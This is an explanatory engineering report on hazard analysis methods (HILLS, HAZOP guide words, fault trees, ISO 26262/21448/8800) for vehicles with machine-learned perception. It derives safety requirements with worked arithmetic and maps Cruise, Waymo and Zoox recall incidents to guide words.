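HILLS, a hazard analysis method for machines with learned components, treats the training data separately. Qi, Conmy and colleagues (2022) present it in *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems*. They argue that an ordinary HAZOP can't handle the complexity of such machines, so they split the analysis into three levels. Their example is an underwater vehicle that has to find a dock. Its cameras send images to YOLO, a widely used object detector, and the vehicle plans its path from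 YOLO's output.

| Level | Parts that the team examines |
| --- | --- |
| System | User, hardware, data transmission |
| Machine-learning lifecycle | Data collection, labelling, data preparation, choice of training settings, deployment, localisation |
| Inside the network | Feature extraction, object detection |

Localisation seems out of place at the lifecycle level, as it is something the vehicle does under way and not a stage of development.

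A deviation in development can't hurt anyone until the vehicle is in the water, so Qi and colleagues call its result a "latent hazard". They also reinterpret some of the classical guide words. "Less" and "more" refer to the amount of data, and "part of" means that a structure, definition or setting is incomplete. They add five new words:

- **Wrong:** a setting or value is wrong.
- **Invalid:** a value or flow of data is invalid, perhaps because it conflicts with another component.
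- **Incomplete:** a value is incomplete.
- **Incapable:** nobody can label part of the data.
- **Perturbed:** an attacker has altered the data.

The guide word "perturbed" prompts a team to think of attackers, which Molloy and McDermid's analysis doesn't do. At the lifecycle level, it helps the team identify data poisoning, in which someone contaminates the training images. Qi and colleagues suggest checking where the data came from.

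They don't follow a single misclassification through all three levels, but it is possible to do so from their text and tables:

1. **System.** The vehicle crashes or fails to turn away from an obstacle. One possible cause is that the detector misclassified the obstacle. The analysis can't go further at this level because none of its parts covers training.
2. **Lifecycle.** The team applies "wrong" to labelling. Someone has given training images the wrong labels, and the latent hazard is low prediction accuracy. The suggested remedies are to check the labels and to require a minimum reliability for critical objects.
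3. **Inside the network.** The team applies "wrong" to feature extraction, the stage at which the network picks out edges, shapes and other patterns. The latent hazard is a wrong output. Possible causes include a poor choice of training settings or of kernel size, which is the size of the image patch that each filter examines. One remedy is to use software that estimates which layers contributed most to the error.

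The second step is the most useful because it leads the team to consider people and decisions that a perception analysis would otherwise leave out. If labellers overlooked cyclists behind parked cars, the network may have learned to ignore those cyclists. A team that examined only the finished car could see that it missed cyclists, but nothing would prompt them to check the labels.

The third step adds less than it seems to. Nearly all the causes that Qi and colleagues list inside the network are choices its developers made, such as the number of layers, the learning rate or the kernel size. These choices are visible in the code, and the lifecycle level already includes choosing the training settings as one of its parts. "Wrong feature extraction" does describe something that happens inside the network, but nobody specified which features the network should extract, so the team has no design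 intent to compare the extracted features with.

One of the listed problems inside the network is easy to observe. Many networks contain units that output zero whenever their input is negative. If the learning rate is too high, training can push a unit so far that its input is negative for every image. The unit then always outputs zero and usually stops learning, which engineers call the "dying ReLU" problem. They can find these units by running a large set of images through the network and listing those that never respond. The intent is clear enough here, since a unit that never responds is useless.

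Qi and colleagues propose two ways to connect the levels. The first is to look for matching guide words, so that "no localisation" at one level might explain "no action" at another. They admit that this works only in ideal cases, because experts may choose different words for the same thing. Even when experts use the words consistently, a cause and its effect often need different ones. Matching would miss, for example, that a "wrong" label in the training data can lead to "no" pedestrian in the world model.

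The second is a Bayesian network, a diagram that links causes to effects with probabilities. Suppose experts believe that one training set in ten has serious labelling errors. They also believe that a detector fails a test on cyclists 60% of the time if its training set has such errors, and 20% of the time if it doesn't. If a detector fails the test, the probability of labelling errors rises from 10% to

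0.1 × 0.6 / (0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.2) = 25%

This would help the team decide what to check first, but the answer depends on how accurate the experts' estimates are. Qi and colleagues use only illustrative probabilities in their example and call the practical use of such networks an open challenge.

The evidence for HILLS is weaker than the evidence for CV-HAZOP. Qi and colleagues applied HILLS to one vehicle, and they report no comparison with an ordinary HAZOP and no experiment testing whether the listed causes produce errors. Some entries are as vague as the ones they are meant to replace. For example, "Keep classifier accuracy/reliability for critical objects >X" is a goal, and an engineer would still have to work out how to reach it.

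### When an accurate output is dangerous

Guide words start from a departure from intent. But Smith, Denney and Pai (2020), in *Hazard Contribution Modes of Machine Learning Components*, point out that a learned component can also contribute to a hazard when its output is accurate. They classify dangerous outputs by whether they are accurate and whether they are the kind of performance the developers expected from their tests.

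| Mode | Example from Smith and colleagues | Closest guide word |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Expected and accurate | The system locates a lane marking precisely, but road workers have replaced that marking | Other than |
| Expected with error | Small sensor errors add up, and the lane boundary appears farther away than it is | More |
| Unexpected and accurate | An unmanned aircraft banks left to avoid a collision, as it learned to do, but the rules require both aircraft to bank right | None for perception, since this is a decision |
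| Unexpected with error | The system misses a pedestrian in dark clothes against a dark background | No |

The classification depends on three separate limits: the largest error that still counts as accurate, the largest the requirement permits, and the largest that is safe. Suppose a distance estimate counts as accurate if it is within 1 metre, and the requirement permits an error of 3 metres. If engineers have cut the planner's margin in the lorry example to 2 metres, an error of 2.5 metres meets the requirement, but the car hits the lorry at about 2.4 m/s. Smith and colleagues would call this case "expected with error". If the margin were half a metre, an error of 0.8 metres would count as accurate but still cause a collision. A team that recorded only whether the component met its requirement would miss both cases.

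Guide words can capture the example of the old lane marking, since Molloy and McDermid's table already has a row in which the system takes other markings for lane markings. The output is accurate only in the sense that there is a painted line where the system reports one, and it is wrong about the lane that drivers should now follow. The mode adds a reason to check the reference itself. If labellers marked every painted line as a lane marking, the network's output is consistent with its training data, and a test with the same labelling rule would score it as correct.

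The choice of remedy depends on whether an output is expected or unexpected. Smith and colleagues suggest that developers can largely prevent the expected ones, for example by adding the missing conditions to the training data or by penalising dangerous errors more heavily during training. For unexpected outputs, they emphasise protection while the vehicle is running more, such as monitors and a second, different system for the same function. They suspect that many unexpected outputs arise because road conditions differ from those in the training data (dataset shift) or because testing was incomplete.

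The four modes are much weaker prompts than guide words. A team can picture "no pedestrian", but "unexpected with error" could be almost anything. The categories also depend on what the developers have tested. If a network misses pedestrians in dark clothes, that error becomes expected once the developers test for it, although the network hasn't changed. Smith and colleagues describe the modes as a guide to systematic thinking and say that they aren't complete. After a guide word has suggested a deviation, the modes seem most useful for asking whether it could happen even if the output matches the labels, and whether the planned tests would reveal it.

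### Can a prompt find a cause that nobody can see?

In a chemical plant, an engineer who suspects a jammed valve can go and look at it. A trained network may contain millions of numbers, and there is usually no single one that an engineer can point to as the reason it missed a pedestrian. A prompt can still suggest a cause, but the team needs an experiment to check it. For the pedestrian in dark clothes, the analysis might look like this (the experiments are illustrations):

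| Suspected cause | Prompt | Experiment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The coat reflects too little light | CV-HAZOP: object, no, reflectance | Repeat the scene with a lighter coat |
| The exposure is too short | CV-HAZOP: camera electronics, less, exposure | Repeat the scene with a longer exposure |
| The training images show too few such pedestrians | HILLS: data collection, less | Retrain with more of them and test on new images |
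| Labellers overlooked such pedestrians | HILLS: labelling, wrong | Ask other people to relabel a sample |
| A layer discards faint details | HILLS: feature extraction, wrong | Retrain with a different setting for that layer |

These experiments show which changes reduce the error, and that is often enough to choose a remedy. They don't require understanding the network's internal numbers.

Guide words don't always identify a single cause. Suppose the network misses 20 of 100 pedestrians in dark coats. It misses only 5 if the same pedestrians wear lighter coats, and only 8 if they keep the dark coats but the network is retrained with more images of dark coats. The first change prevents 15 misses and the second prevents 12, for a total of 27, but there were only 20 misses. If neither change causes new misses, at least 7 pedestrians would have been detected with either change alone. Those misses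 required both a dark coat and too few training images of dark coats, so the table should list the combination as the cause.

The hardest causes to find are patterns that the network has learned without anyone intending it. Zendel describes one revealed by WildDash, which includes 15 images that no driving system should be expected to handle, among them an aquarium and an upside-down street. In upside-down images, the network's labels at the top of the picture visibly conflicted between road and sky. The network had partly learned to recognise the sky by its position, which works well as long as the camera is the right way up.

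A guide word can help a team find a hidden cause if it suggests an input that exposes the cause. "Reverse", for example, could have prompted a team to try an upside-down image. But someone still has to think of that input. A network trained mostly on pedestrians at crossings might rely on the painted stripes, and no guide word refers to stripes. A team could look for such patterns by asking what nearly always appears with a pedestrian in the training images, then testing scenes without it. Until then, the causes column should distinguish tested causes from suspected ones.

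## How does an identified hazard become a safety requirement?

A row in a HAZOP table describes a hazard but doesn't oblige anyone to fix it. When the analysis finds a cause that someone must make rarer, detect or make harmless, the team writes a derived safety requirement (DSR). Molloy and McDermid left the DSRs out of their published tables, so the following row is an illustration in their format.

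| Column | Entry |
| --- | --- |
| Function | Automatic emergency braking |
| Parameter | Presence of a pedestrian in the car's path |
| Guide word | Late |
| Deviation | The pedestrian enters the world model later than a safe stop requires |
| Hazard | The car brakes too late |
| Situation | Urban road, 50 km/h |
| Consequence | The car hits the pedestrian |
| Causes | Dark clothes at dusk, a dirty lens, slow processing, a tracker that waits for several detections |
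| DSR | To be written |

The obvious first draft of a requirement, "The system shall detect pedestrians in time", is too vague to test. It doesn't specify which pedestrians count, how fast the car is going or how many tenths of a second "in time" allows.

### What can a requirement do about the error?

A DSR can prevent the error, detect it before the planner relies on it, or limit the harm it does. These examples are illustrations, based on the kinds of DSR that Molloy and McDermid suggest:

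| Purpose | Requirement for the late pedestrian | Possible test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prevent | The training images include pedestrians in dark clothes at dusk | Measure detection times for such pedestrians in new videos |
| Prevent | Training penalises a missed pedestrian in the car's path more heavily than one on a distant pavement | Compare misses in the two places |
| Detect | The software flags a lidar object in the lane that the camera doesn't report | Delete a pedestrian from recorded camera data |
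| Detect | The camera recognises that dirt covers part of its lens | Put dirt on the lens |
| Limit | The car slows down when the camera is impaired | Cover the camera and measure the speed |

Preventing perception errors can involve changing the training data, the network's architecture or the loss function, which scores the network's errors during training. Molloy and McDermid mention that networks can be susceptible to some of the same geometric illusions as people, such as the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which arrowheads make two equal lines appear to have different lengths. They suggest training on more scenes without straight lines and right angles.

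Even with a requirement on training, the finished network still needs testing, because it may not learn what the developers intended. Training to meet one requirement can also make the network perform worse in other ways. In *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021) trained a small ground robot's sign detector to withstand slightly altered images. Its average precision, a common accuracy score for detectors, fell from 0.98 to about 0.81.

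A simple check can reject an impossible value, such as a negative distance, but not a credible error, such as a distance that is 10% too long. Hawkins and colleagues suggest an extra guide word, "erroneous but credible", for errors of the second kind. To catch such an error, the software needs a second source of information that is different enough from the first to fail at different times. Two identical cameras with identical networks would probably miss the same pedestrian.

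The car can limit the effect by slowing down, stopping or handing control to a driver. A handover won't help the pedestrian in the table, because the car would reach them in about a second and a half. Handovers suit problems that develop slowly, such as thickening fog, but Hawkins and colleagues warn that they tend to happen in difficult situations, when the driver needs the most skill. They describe a less drastic option, the reduced operating domain, in which the system continues under tighter restrictions. For example, a shuttle that loses its long-range sensors could carry its passengers to a safe place at low speed.

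### How late is too late?

Suppose the car is travelling at 50 km/h (13.9 m/s), brakes at 7 m/s² and needs half a second to detect the pedestrian and apply the brakes. Its stopping distance is

speed × delay + speed² / (2 × braking) = 6.9 + 13.8 = 20.7 metres

If the planner starts to respond at exactly that distance, any distance the car loses to an error leads to a collision, at a speed of

impact speed = √(2 × braking × distance lost)

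| Error | Distance lost | Impact speed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The system overstates the distance by 10% | 1.9 m | 18 km/h |
| Detection is 0.3 seconds late | 4.2 m | 27 km/h |

In the first case, the estimate is 20.7 metres when the pedestrian is 18.8 metres away. If the system also delivers every estimate 0.3 seconds late, the lost distances add up and the car hits the pedestrian at 33 km/h. Impact speed grows with the square root of the lost distance, so losing only half a metre still means an impact at about 10 km/h.

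The planner therefore needs a margin, and the team has to divide it between the possible errors. With a 3-metre margin, the planner responds at an estimated 23.7 metres. A 5% overstatement then uses up 1.1 metres of the margin and an extra delay of 0.1 seconds uses up 1.4 metres, which leaves half a metre even if both occur. If perception normally takes 0.3 of the original 0.5 seconds, the team can write:

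- While the car is travelling at up to 50 km/h on a dry road, the perception system shall not overstate the distance to a pedestrian in its path by more than 5%.
- When a pedestrian enters the car's path at least 24 metres ahead, the perception system shall add them to the world model within 0.4 seconds.

This wording follows a pattern that Hawkins and colleagues recommend, in which a requirement starts with the state ("while") or event ("when") that makes it apply. Leaving out "on a dry road" would be a serious mistake, because a car that can brake at only 5 m/s² on a wet road needs 26.2 metres to stop. If its planner still responds at 23.7 metres, the car would hit the pedestrian at about 18 km/h, even with perfect perception.

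The same arithmetic can help the team choose between types of DSR. At 40 km/h, the car stops in 14.4 metres on a dry road. If detection is 0.3 seconds late, the car needs 17.7 metres, which is still less than it needs at 50 km/h with no error. If the engineers can't speed up detection at dusk, they can limit the car's speed instead.

The team also needs a limit on false alarms, since a car that brakes all the time would satisfy both requirements. Suppose the camera delivers ten frames per second and the detector reports a non-existent pedestrian in 1% of them, with each error independent of the others. A tracker that accepts a single detection would produce 360 false pedestrians per hour. One that waits for three detections in a row would produce about one every 28 hours, but the wait takes 0.2 seconds, during which the car travels 2.8 metres.

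### Why isn't a miss rate enough?

At ten frames per second, three misses in a row delay detection of a pedestrian by 0.3 seconds, which led to the 27 km/h impact. As in the earlier left-turn example, the miss rate doesn't determine how often this happens, so a simpler requirement that the detector miss a pedestrian in no more than 10% of frames would not be enough.

If a detector misses 10% of frames and its misses are independent, the probability that it misses three given consecutive frames is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001. If a second detector also misses 10% of frames, but has an 80% chance of missing the next frame after each miss, the probability is 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.064, which is 64 times as high. A run of misses lasts 1.1 frames on average for the first detector and 5 frames for the second.

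The difference also affects the choice of remedy. Halving the second detector's miss rate without changing the persistence of its misses lowers the probability of three misses in a row to 0.032. Keeping the miss rate at 10% but halving the persistence to 40% lowers it to 0.016. A team that looked only at the miss rate would choose the first improvement and see no benefit in the second.

A better requirement limits how many frames in a row the detector may miss. The 0.1 seconds of extra delay in the budget allow for one missed frame, so the requirement could be that the detector never misses a pedestrian within 30 metres in two consecutive frames. The team can't demonstrate that this never happens, so it also has to set the share of encounters in which it may happen. An encounter is one meeting with one pedestrian, however many frames it lasts. The team could take such requirements directly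 from the hazardous misperception patterns of Salay and colleagues.

### From "stop at the crossing" to a set of training images

Users of AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), York's 2021 guidance for learned components, start with the safety requirements that the vehicle's designers have assigned to a component. They translate these into performance requirements, which define how good the output must be, and robustness requirements, which define the conditions in which it must stay that good. Molloy and McDermid knew of no analysis method that would supply the safety requirements that AMLAS starts from, and they intended their HAZOP to do this.

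*Assuring the Safety of Machine Learning for Pedestrian Detection at Crossings* (Gauerhof, Hawkins and colleagues, 2020) uses an earlier version of the York process to turn an identified hazard into a safety requirement. In its example, a self-driving car with a stereo camera approaches a crossing in the UK in daylight.

| Level | Requirement (shortened) |
| --- | --- |
| Vehicle | The car stops at the crossing if a pedestrian is crossing |
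| Detector, performance | From 50 metres away, it identifies pedestrians on or close to the crossing |
| | It misses each of them in no more than 1 in 5 frames |
| | It places them within 50 cm of their real position |
| Detector, robustness | It performs as required in every situation within the operational design domain |
| | It performs as required despite defined failures of other components |
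| Training data | The images show types of crossing found on UK roads, from the position of the car's own camera |
| | They cover a sufficient range of distances, weather, pedestrians and partly hidden pedestrians |
| | Every label box contains the whole pedestrian and is at most 10% larger than necessary |

The vehicle and detector requirements would be the same if the detector were ordinary software. The data requirements are the first that are specific to machine learning. If labellers draw boxes around only the visible part of a pedestrian, the network may learn to do the same, so the rule about label boxes could help prevent the distance error in the earlier example of a pedestrian behind a parked car.

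Each number in a safety requirement needs checking. Gauerhof and colleagues assume a top speed of 60 km/h and comfortable braking that takes off about 20 km/h each second, and conclude that the car needs around 50 metres to stop. With these figures, the car brakes for 3 seconds at an average of 30 km/h, which covers only 25 metres. A delay of 1.5 seconds before braking would account for the other 25 metres, but their justification doesn't mention one. Overestimating the stopping distance is safer for the pedestrian, but it makes the detector's task harder, because a person 50 metres away is half as tall in the image as one at 25 metres.

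The "1 in 5 frames" limit is ambiguous. If it is an average over a long sequence, the detector could miss 10 consecutive frames out of 50. At 30 frames per second, that is a third of a second, in which a car at 60 km/h travels 5.6 metres. If the limit applies to every run of five consecutive frames, the detector can never miss two in a row. Gauerhof and colleagues probably mean the second, because they justify the limit by saying that the next component ignores changes that last a single frame, but a supplier could still build a detector that meets only the first.

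The planner should also allow for the permitted 50 cm error when it judges whether a pedestrian is "close", defined as within one metre of the crossing. A pedestrian 80 cm from the crossing could appear 1.3 metres away, and the car would then drive on. The planner should therefore count anyone who appears within 1.5 metres as close.

Gauerhof and colleagues deliberately exclude unnecessary stops from their analysis. They acknowledge that a full analysis could produce a requirement against such stops. It should, because a car that stopped at every crossing would satisfy the vehicle-level requirement in the table.

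"Sufficient range" is the weakest part of the list because it has no number. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) describes an attempt to apply AMLAS to a complete pedestrian emergency braking system in a simulator, and notes that a specific case leaves many details to analyse, specify and validate. In a data requirement, a team could replace "sufficient" with a minimum number of different pedestrians for each combination of distance, lighting and clothing. Visual-hazard checklists such as CV-HAZOP would help the team choose the combinations.

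### Setting a target with a fault tree

None of these requirements specifies how often the detector may fail. To determine that, Dong and colleagues combine HAZOP with a fault tree, a diagram that traces an unwanted event down to the basic failures that could cause it. An OR gate means that any one of the failures below it is enough to cause the event above it, while an AND gate means that all of them have to happen.

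Dong and colleagues' main example is an underwater vehicle that inspects pipelines and other structures. In one row of the HAZOP, the object detector misclassifies something and sends a wrong value to the path planner, and the vehicle may come too close to a structure or hit it. They found such rows hard to convert directly into a fault tree, because one deviation can have several causes and several consequences. So they first write out chains of events, each leading from a single cause to a single consequence. Each chain becomes one path through the tree. The team sets a tolerable probability for the event at the top of the tree and works down to find how often each component may fail.

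For the late pedestrian, an illustrative tree might start with a target of one failure to brake in time per million encounters. The team divides this as follows:

| Event | Permitted probability per encounter |
| --- | --- |
| The pedestrian isn't in the world model in time | 8 in 10 million |
| The planner responds wrongly | 1 in 10 million |
| The brakes fail | 1 in 10 million |

Any of the three events is enough to cause a failure, so their probabilities add up to the target. (Adding is accurate enough for such small numbers.) If the first event happens only when the camera and the radar both miss the pedestrian, the camera can be allowed to miss 1 pedestrian in 1,000 and the radar 8 in 10,000, because 0.001 × 0.0008 is 8 in 10 million. Both targets are much easier to meet than one in a million.

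These figures hold only if the two sensors fail independently. If heavy spray hides 1 pedestrian in 100,000 from both sensors, spray alone causes ten times as many failures as the target permits. No improvement to the camera's network would fix that. The fault tree needs a separate entry for spray, and the car probably needs a requirement to slow down in heavy spray.

Dong and colleagues check a classifier against its target by estimating the probability that it misclassifies the next input it receives in use. They weight the error rate for each kind of input by how often that kind occurs. Suppose 90% of a camera's images are taken in daylight and 10% at dusk, and the network misclassifies 0.1% of the daylight images and 2% of the dusk images. The weighted error rate is 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 2% = 0.29%. A test set with equal numbers of both would give 1.05%.

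This measure doesn't work well for late pedestrian detection because it treats successive inputs as independent, so it can't distinguish between the two detectors with a 10% miss rate. Dong and colleagues also cover only classification and leave detection timing, localisation and tracking for later work. A team could keep their fault tree but measure late detections per encounter instead of errors per image.

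The top-level safety target is the hardest number to justify. Dong and colleagues suggest basing it on the performance of the human divers and remote operators who do the job now, but they warn that data on them may be lacking. For cars, a team could start from accident statistics, though it would still have to decide how much safer than a human driver the car should be.

### What do the standards require at this step?

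Under ISO 26262, the standard for faults, engineers rate each hazardous event by severity, exposure (how often the situation occurs) and controllability (whether someone can still avert the harm). The ratings determine an Automotive Safety Integrity Level from A to D, or "QM" (quality management) if the event needs no level. Suppose a late stop could kill a pedestrian and the car often meets pedestrians. The level is D if hardly anyone could avert the collision, and C if a driver normally could. The level determines how rigorously engineers must guard against faults, such as a memory error that delays the image, but it doesn't limit how often a network without faults may miss someone.

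ISO 21448, the standard for insufficiencies, covers this second problem. In *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026), Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues at the chip maker Qualcomm explain how the two standards can lead to different results. Their example is a feature that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on motorways. The car is on a similar road beside the motorway, but the software wrongly places it on the motorway and offers the feature.

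Under ISO 26262, engineers rate this event QM, partly because the driver remains responsible. Under ISO 21448, they still have to assess the remaining risk, because the same severity and controllability ratings are above zero. They set an acceptance criterion for the whole function, for example that it is at least as safe as a competent human driver. They then break this criterion down into validation targets, which are measurable goals for particular types of scenario.

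ISO/PAS 8800, a 2024 specification for artificial intelligence in road vehicles, adds requirements for the learned component itself. Abbaspour and colleagues say engineers should derive these requirements from sources that include the safety requirements assigned to the component, safety analyses, and weaknesses found in operation. The analyses they recommend include HAZOP. Engineers also have to link each requirement to the data it depends on, monitor the system after release, and approve it again after any change.

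Abbaspour and colleagues derive nine such requirements for the motorway feature and describe them as a proof of concept. Two of them show how easily numbers can go wrong:

- The software must correctly judge whether the car is on a permitted road at least 99% of the time, with no more than one false judgement in ten hours. Another requirement has it calculate its confidence in this at least five times per second, or 180,000 times in ten hours. If each calculation counts as a judgement, 99% accuracy allows 1,800 errors, and the second limit allows one. The two fit together only if a "false judgement" means a whole episode of errors.
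- If the estimated position drifts by more than 3 metres in 30 seconds, the car must alert the driver and slow to 10 km/h or less. On a motorway, that could cause a rear-end collision.

SACE, the York guidance for whole autonomous systems, includes a step that would catch the second problem. Its version 1.1, from July 2026, mainly changes the part on verification. Hawkins and colleagues ask engineers to proceed roughly as follows:

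1. State how the vehicle must behave, without mentioning its components. "The car shall stop for a pedestrian in its path" belongs here, but the 5% limit on distance errors doesn't.
2. Break this down into requirements for subsystems and then for components. At each level, explain why meeting the detailed requirements would achieve the purpose of the broader one. A link between two entries in a database isn't enough.
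3. Analyse the design at each level for hazardous failures. They recommend HAZOP for the early levels, before anyone has chosen specific components.
4. For each failure, change the design, restrict where or how the vehicle operates, or add a safety requirement. If the existing design is already good enough, record why.
5. After a design change, repeat the analysis in case the change has introduced a new hazard.

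Step 2 is much harder for a learned component than for a brake. An engineer can fairly easily explain why a certain brake force stops the car in 14 metres, but may have little except test results to explain why a certain set of images produces a detector that finds pedestrians within 0.4 seconds.

### Can a test show one failure in a million?

Critics object that no realistic test could confirm a numerical target. If a detector fails in a fraction p of encounters, the probability of no failures in n independent encounters is (1 − p)ⁿ, or approximately e^(−np). This falls to 5% when np is about 3. To show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below one in a million, the team therefore needs about 3 million encounters without a failure.

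Counting video frames doesn't solve this, because ten minutes of video at 30 frames per second contain 18,000 frames but perhaps only 40 pedestrians. Retraining the network also changes the detector, so strictly speaking the count starts again.

The team could instead test the sensors separately, since the fault tree sets an easier target for each. The camera needs about 3,000 encounters without a failure and the radar 3,750. But this assumes that the sensors fail independently, and checking that assumption again takes millions of encounters. The team would have to show that the radar also finds the pedestrians that the camera misses, which requires 3,750 camera misses. If the camera misses 1 pedestrian in 1,000, collecting that many misses takes 3.75 million ordinary encounters. The team can save time by provoking misses with dark clothing, low sun and spray, although the radar's results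 may then differ from those on ordinary roads.

Simulation can provide millions of encounters cheaply, but Hawkins and colleagues ask engineers to justify explicitly the assumption that simulated pedestrians are as hard to detect as real ones. They also discuss formal verification, a mathematical proof that a model of the system always has a certain property. A proof covers every case in the model, but the model may leave out something that matters on the road. They advise using formal methods cautiously and alongside testing.

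Dong and colleagues try to learn more from each labelled example. They divide the possible inputs into small regions, assume that everything in a region has the same correct label, and test many variations within it. On artificial two-dimensional data, the ordinary test error was 1.8%, while their method estimated an error rate of 0.49% in use. Images have too many regions to check, so the method tests a sample of them. The variations are small pixel changes, which reveal little about whether the model would recognise a pedestrian in an unfamiliar coat. Dong and colleagues also acknowledge that several of their assumptions are hard to justify in practice.

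These replies reduce the problem but don't remove it. The objection is right about the detector, but the requirement at the top of the fault tree applies to the whole car. If tests can't support a failure rate below 1 in 10,000 for the camera, the team should enter that figure in the tree and meet the rest of the requirement by other means, such as a lower speed. At 30 km/h, the car stops in 9.1 metres. If a pedestrian appears 20.7 metres ahead, the detector can miss them in 13 consecutive frames and the car will still stop in time. At 50 km/h, the car won't stop in time if the detector misses them in even one frame.

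## Would the guide words have pointed to the errors behind known crashes and recalls?

The guide words can describe most of the recent errors below, but often only if the team had already chosen an unusual parameter. An analyst can check this by comparing the vehicle's world model with ground truth in official records of crashes and recalls, then looking for a parameter and guide word that describe the difference.

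US recall reports are useful for testing the guide words because they describe what the vehicle did and often what the software got wrong. A company files a Part 573 report with NHTSA when it finds a safety defect in its vehicles, so the explanations are the company's, not the regulator's. For a robotaxi, the recall is usually a software update.

The table covers seven events or series of events involving Cruise (GM's former robotaxi business), Waymo (owned by Alphabet) and Zoox (owned by Amazon). In the first six, the world model was wrong, counting predictions about other road users as part of it. The seventh is included for comparison because its world model appears to have been right. "Direct" means the error follows from a parameter most teams would include. "Needs parameter" means a guide word fits, but only with a parameter that a team could easily overlook.

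| Event | World model, and what was true | Parameter and guide word | Remedy | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Zoox, fallen scooter rider, 2025 | Nobody beside the car; a person was lying there | Person near the car, no | Better tracking, and no movement when someone is close | Direct |
| Waymo, closed freeway lanes, 2026 | Lane open; it was closed for construction | Drivable area, as well as | Better recognition, new priorities, lower speed; later, no freeway driving | Direct |
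| Cruise, dragged pedestrian, 2023 | Side collision; the car had hit a person in front of it | Point of impact, other than | New collision-detection software | Needs parameter |
| Waymo, towed pickup, 2023 | Wrong future path; the pickup kept moving at an angle behind a tow truck | Predicted path, other than | Software update | Needs parameter |
| Waymo, utility pole, 2024 | Object with a low "damage score"; it was a wooden utility pole | Damage score, less | Software and map updates | Needs parameter |
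| Waymo, school buses, 2025 | Car in the way of a priority vehicle; it should have stayed put for the school bus | Obstruction of a priority vehicle, as well as | Waiting for the bus takes priority | Needs parameter |
| Waymo, flooded road, 2026 | Possibly impassable water ahead; the water was there | None | Limits on when and where the cars drive | No prompt fits |

### Errors that a prompt leads to directly

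On 8 May 2025, a person on an electric scooter ran into a stopped, empty Zoox robotaxi in San Francisco and fell beside it. The robotaxi then started to move, but stopped without touching the rider, who had minor injuries, according to Carrier Management (2025), an insurance trade publication.

In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037* (2025), Zoox gives the cause as software that could lose track of a person lying in certain places right next to the car at speeds below 0.5 m/s (about 1 mph). The guide word "no" points directly to this deviation, and "intermittent" also fits if the software had detected the rider earlier.

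People at Zoox didn't need a guide word to know that overlooking a person is dangerous. It was harder to realise that this could happen with someone lying down beside a car that was barely moving. A team would have to identify that case when filling in the causes and situation columns. The extra column for operating mode that Molloy and McDermid suggest might have helped, because the team would then have had to consider a car that is about to move off.

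The incidents in closed freeway lanes match a published row even more closely. In April 2026, six Waymo cars drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones in Phoenix. On 18 May, seven more entered closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area by driving between the cones. A car that treats a closed lane as drivable fits the row "drivable area, as well as" in Molloy and McDermid's lane-centring table. The guide word "no", applied to closure signs, also fits the April events.

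The May events may not all have been perception errors. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo writes that its cars failed to recognise the construction zone "and/or" gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards. A car that recognised the zone and entered it anyway had a planning problem. Waymo's update addressed both possibilities and also made the car slow down when it detects that it may be in a construction zone, which limits the harm when recognition is uncertain.

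All of Waymo's driverless cars had this update by 29 June, but the problem came back. Waymo's next filing lists eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, according to AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*, an article on a car enthusiast site. Infobae's *Waymo retira 4.500 robotaxis en EE. UU* (2026) reports that the last three happened three days after Waymo changed its operating limits to keep its cars away from closures. None of the eleven caused a collision. California then barred Waymo from its freeways, and the company stopped freeway driving throughout the US while it worked on a new remedy. By October, Waymo needed better evidence that its remedy worked. An earlier HAZOP row would not have helped it much, because it had known about the hazard since at least April.

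An older Cruise recall also shows how far a deviation can be from its cause. In March 2023, a Cruise robotaxi ran into the back of an articulated bus. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-029* (2023), the car had perceived both sections of the bus as it pulled out of a stop, but then the rear section hid the front one. When the bus slowed down, the software calculated that the hidden front section was still moving forward and pulling the rear section along, so the car braked too late.

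Applying "more" to the speed of the vehicle ahead gives this deviation directly. But a cause such as "misinterpreted radar data" is unlikely to make the team think of the hidden half of a bus. "Part of" might, because it prompts them to ask what the software does when it detects only part of a vehicle.

### Errors that need the right parameter

On 2 October 2023, a car driven by a human hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi braked hard but ran over her. After stopping, it tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres), but she survived.

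The engineering firm Exponent, which analysed the crash for GM, found that the robotaxi had accurately detected, classified and tracked the pedestrian (Axios, *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident*, 2024). She then fell out of the lidar's view (Fox Business, *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*). Carrier Management (2024) lists three errors that contributed to the dragging: the system was wrong about where the woman was, which part of the car had hit her, and where the car itself was. The car was already in the lane next to the kerb, but the system didn't register this.

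Cruise's software chose how to respond to a collision partly from the point of impact. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* (2023), Cruise explains that the software classified the impact as a side collision and commanded the car to pull over, when it should have stayed still. The guide word "other than" describes this error well, but a team would apply it here only if they treated the collision as something the car perceives. An analysis of emergency braking would probably miss the error, because its scenario ends when the car has either stopped in time or hit someone.

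The team therefore needs a scenario that starts after a crash, with parameters such as the point of impact, the car's own lane, and any people under or beside the car. Cruise said its updated software would have kept the car stationary. The Zoox robotaxi began to move beside a person on the ground 19 months later, so it makes sense for a team to take scenarios from other companies' recalls as well as its own.

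Two further crashes involved the predicted path of another vehicle, which isn't a parameter in Molloy and McDermid's lane-centring or cruise-control tables. In December 2023, a tow truck in Phoenix was pulling a pickup backwards and at an angle, so the pickup stuck out into the next lane. A Waymo car hit the pickup, and a second Waymo car hit it several minutes later. Both collisions were at low relative speed and nobody was hurt, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024).

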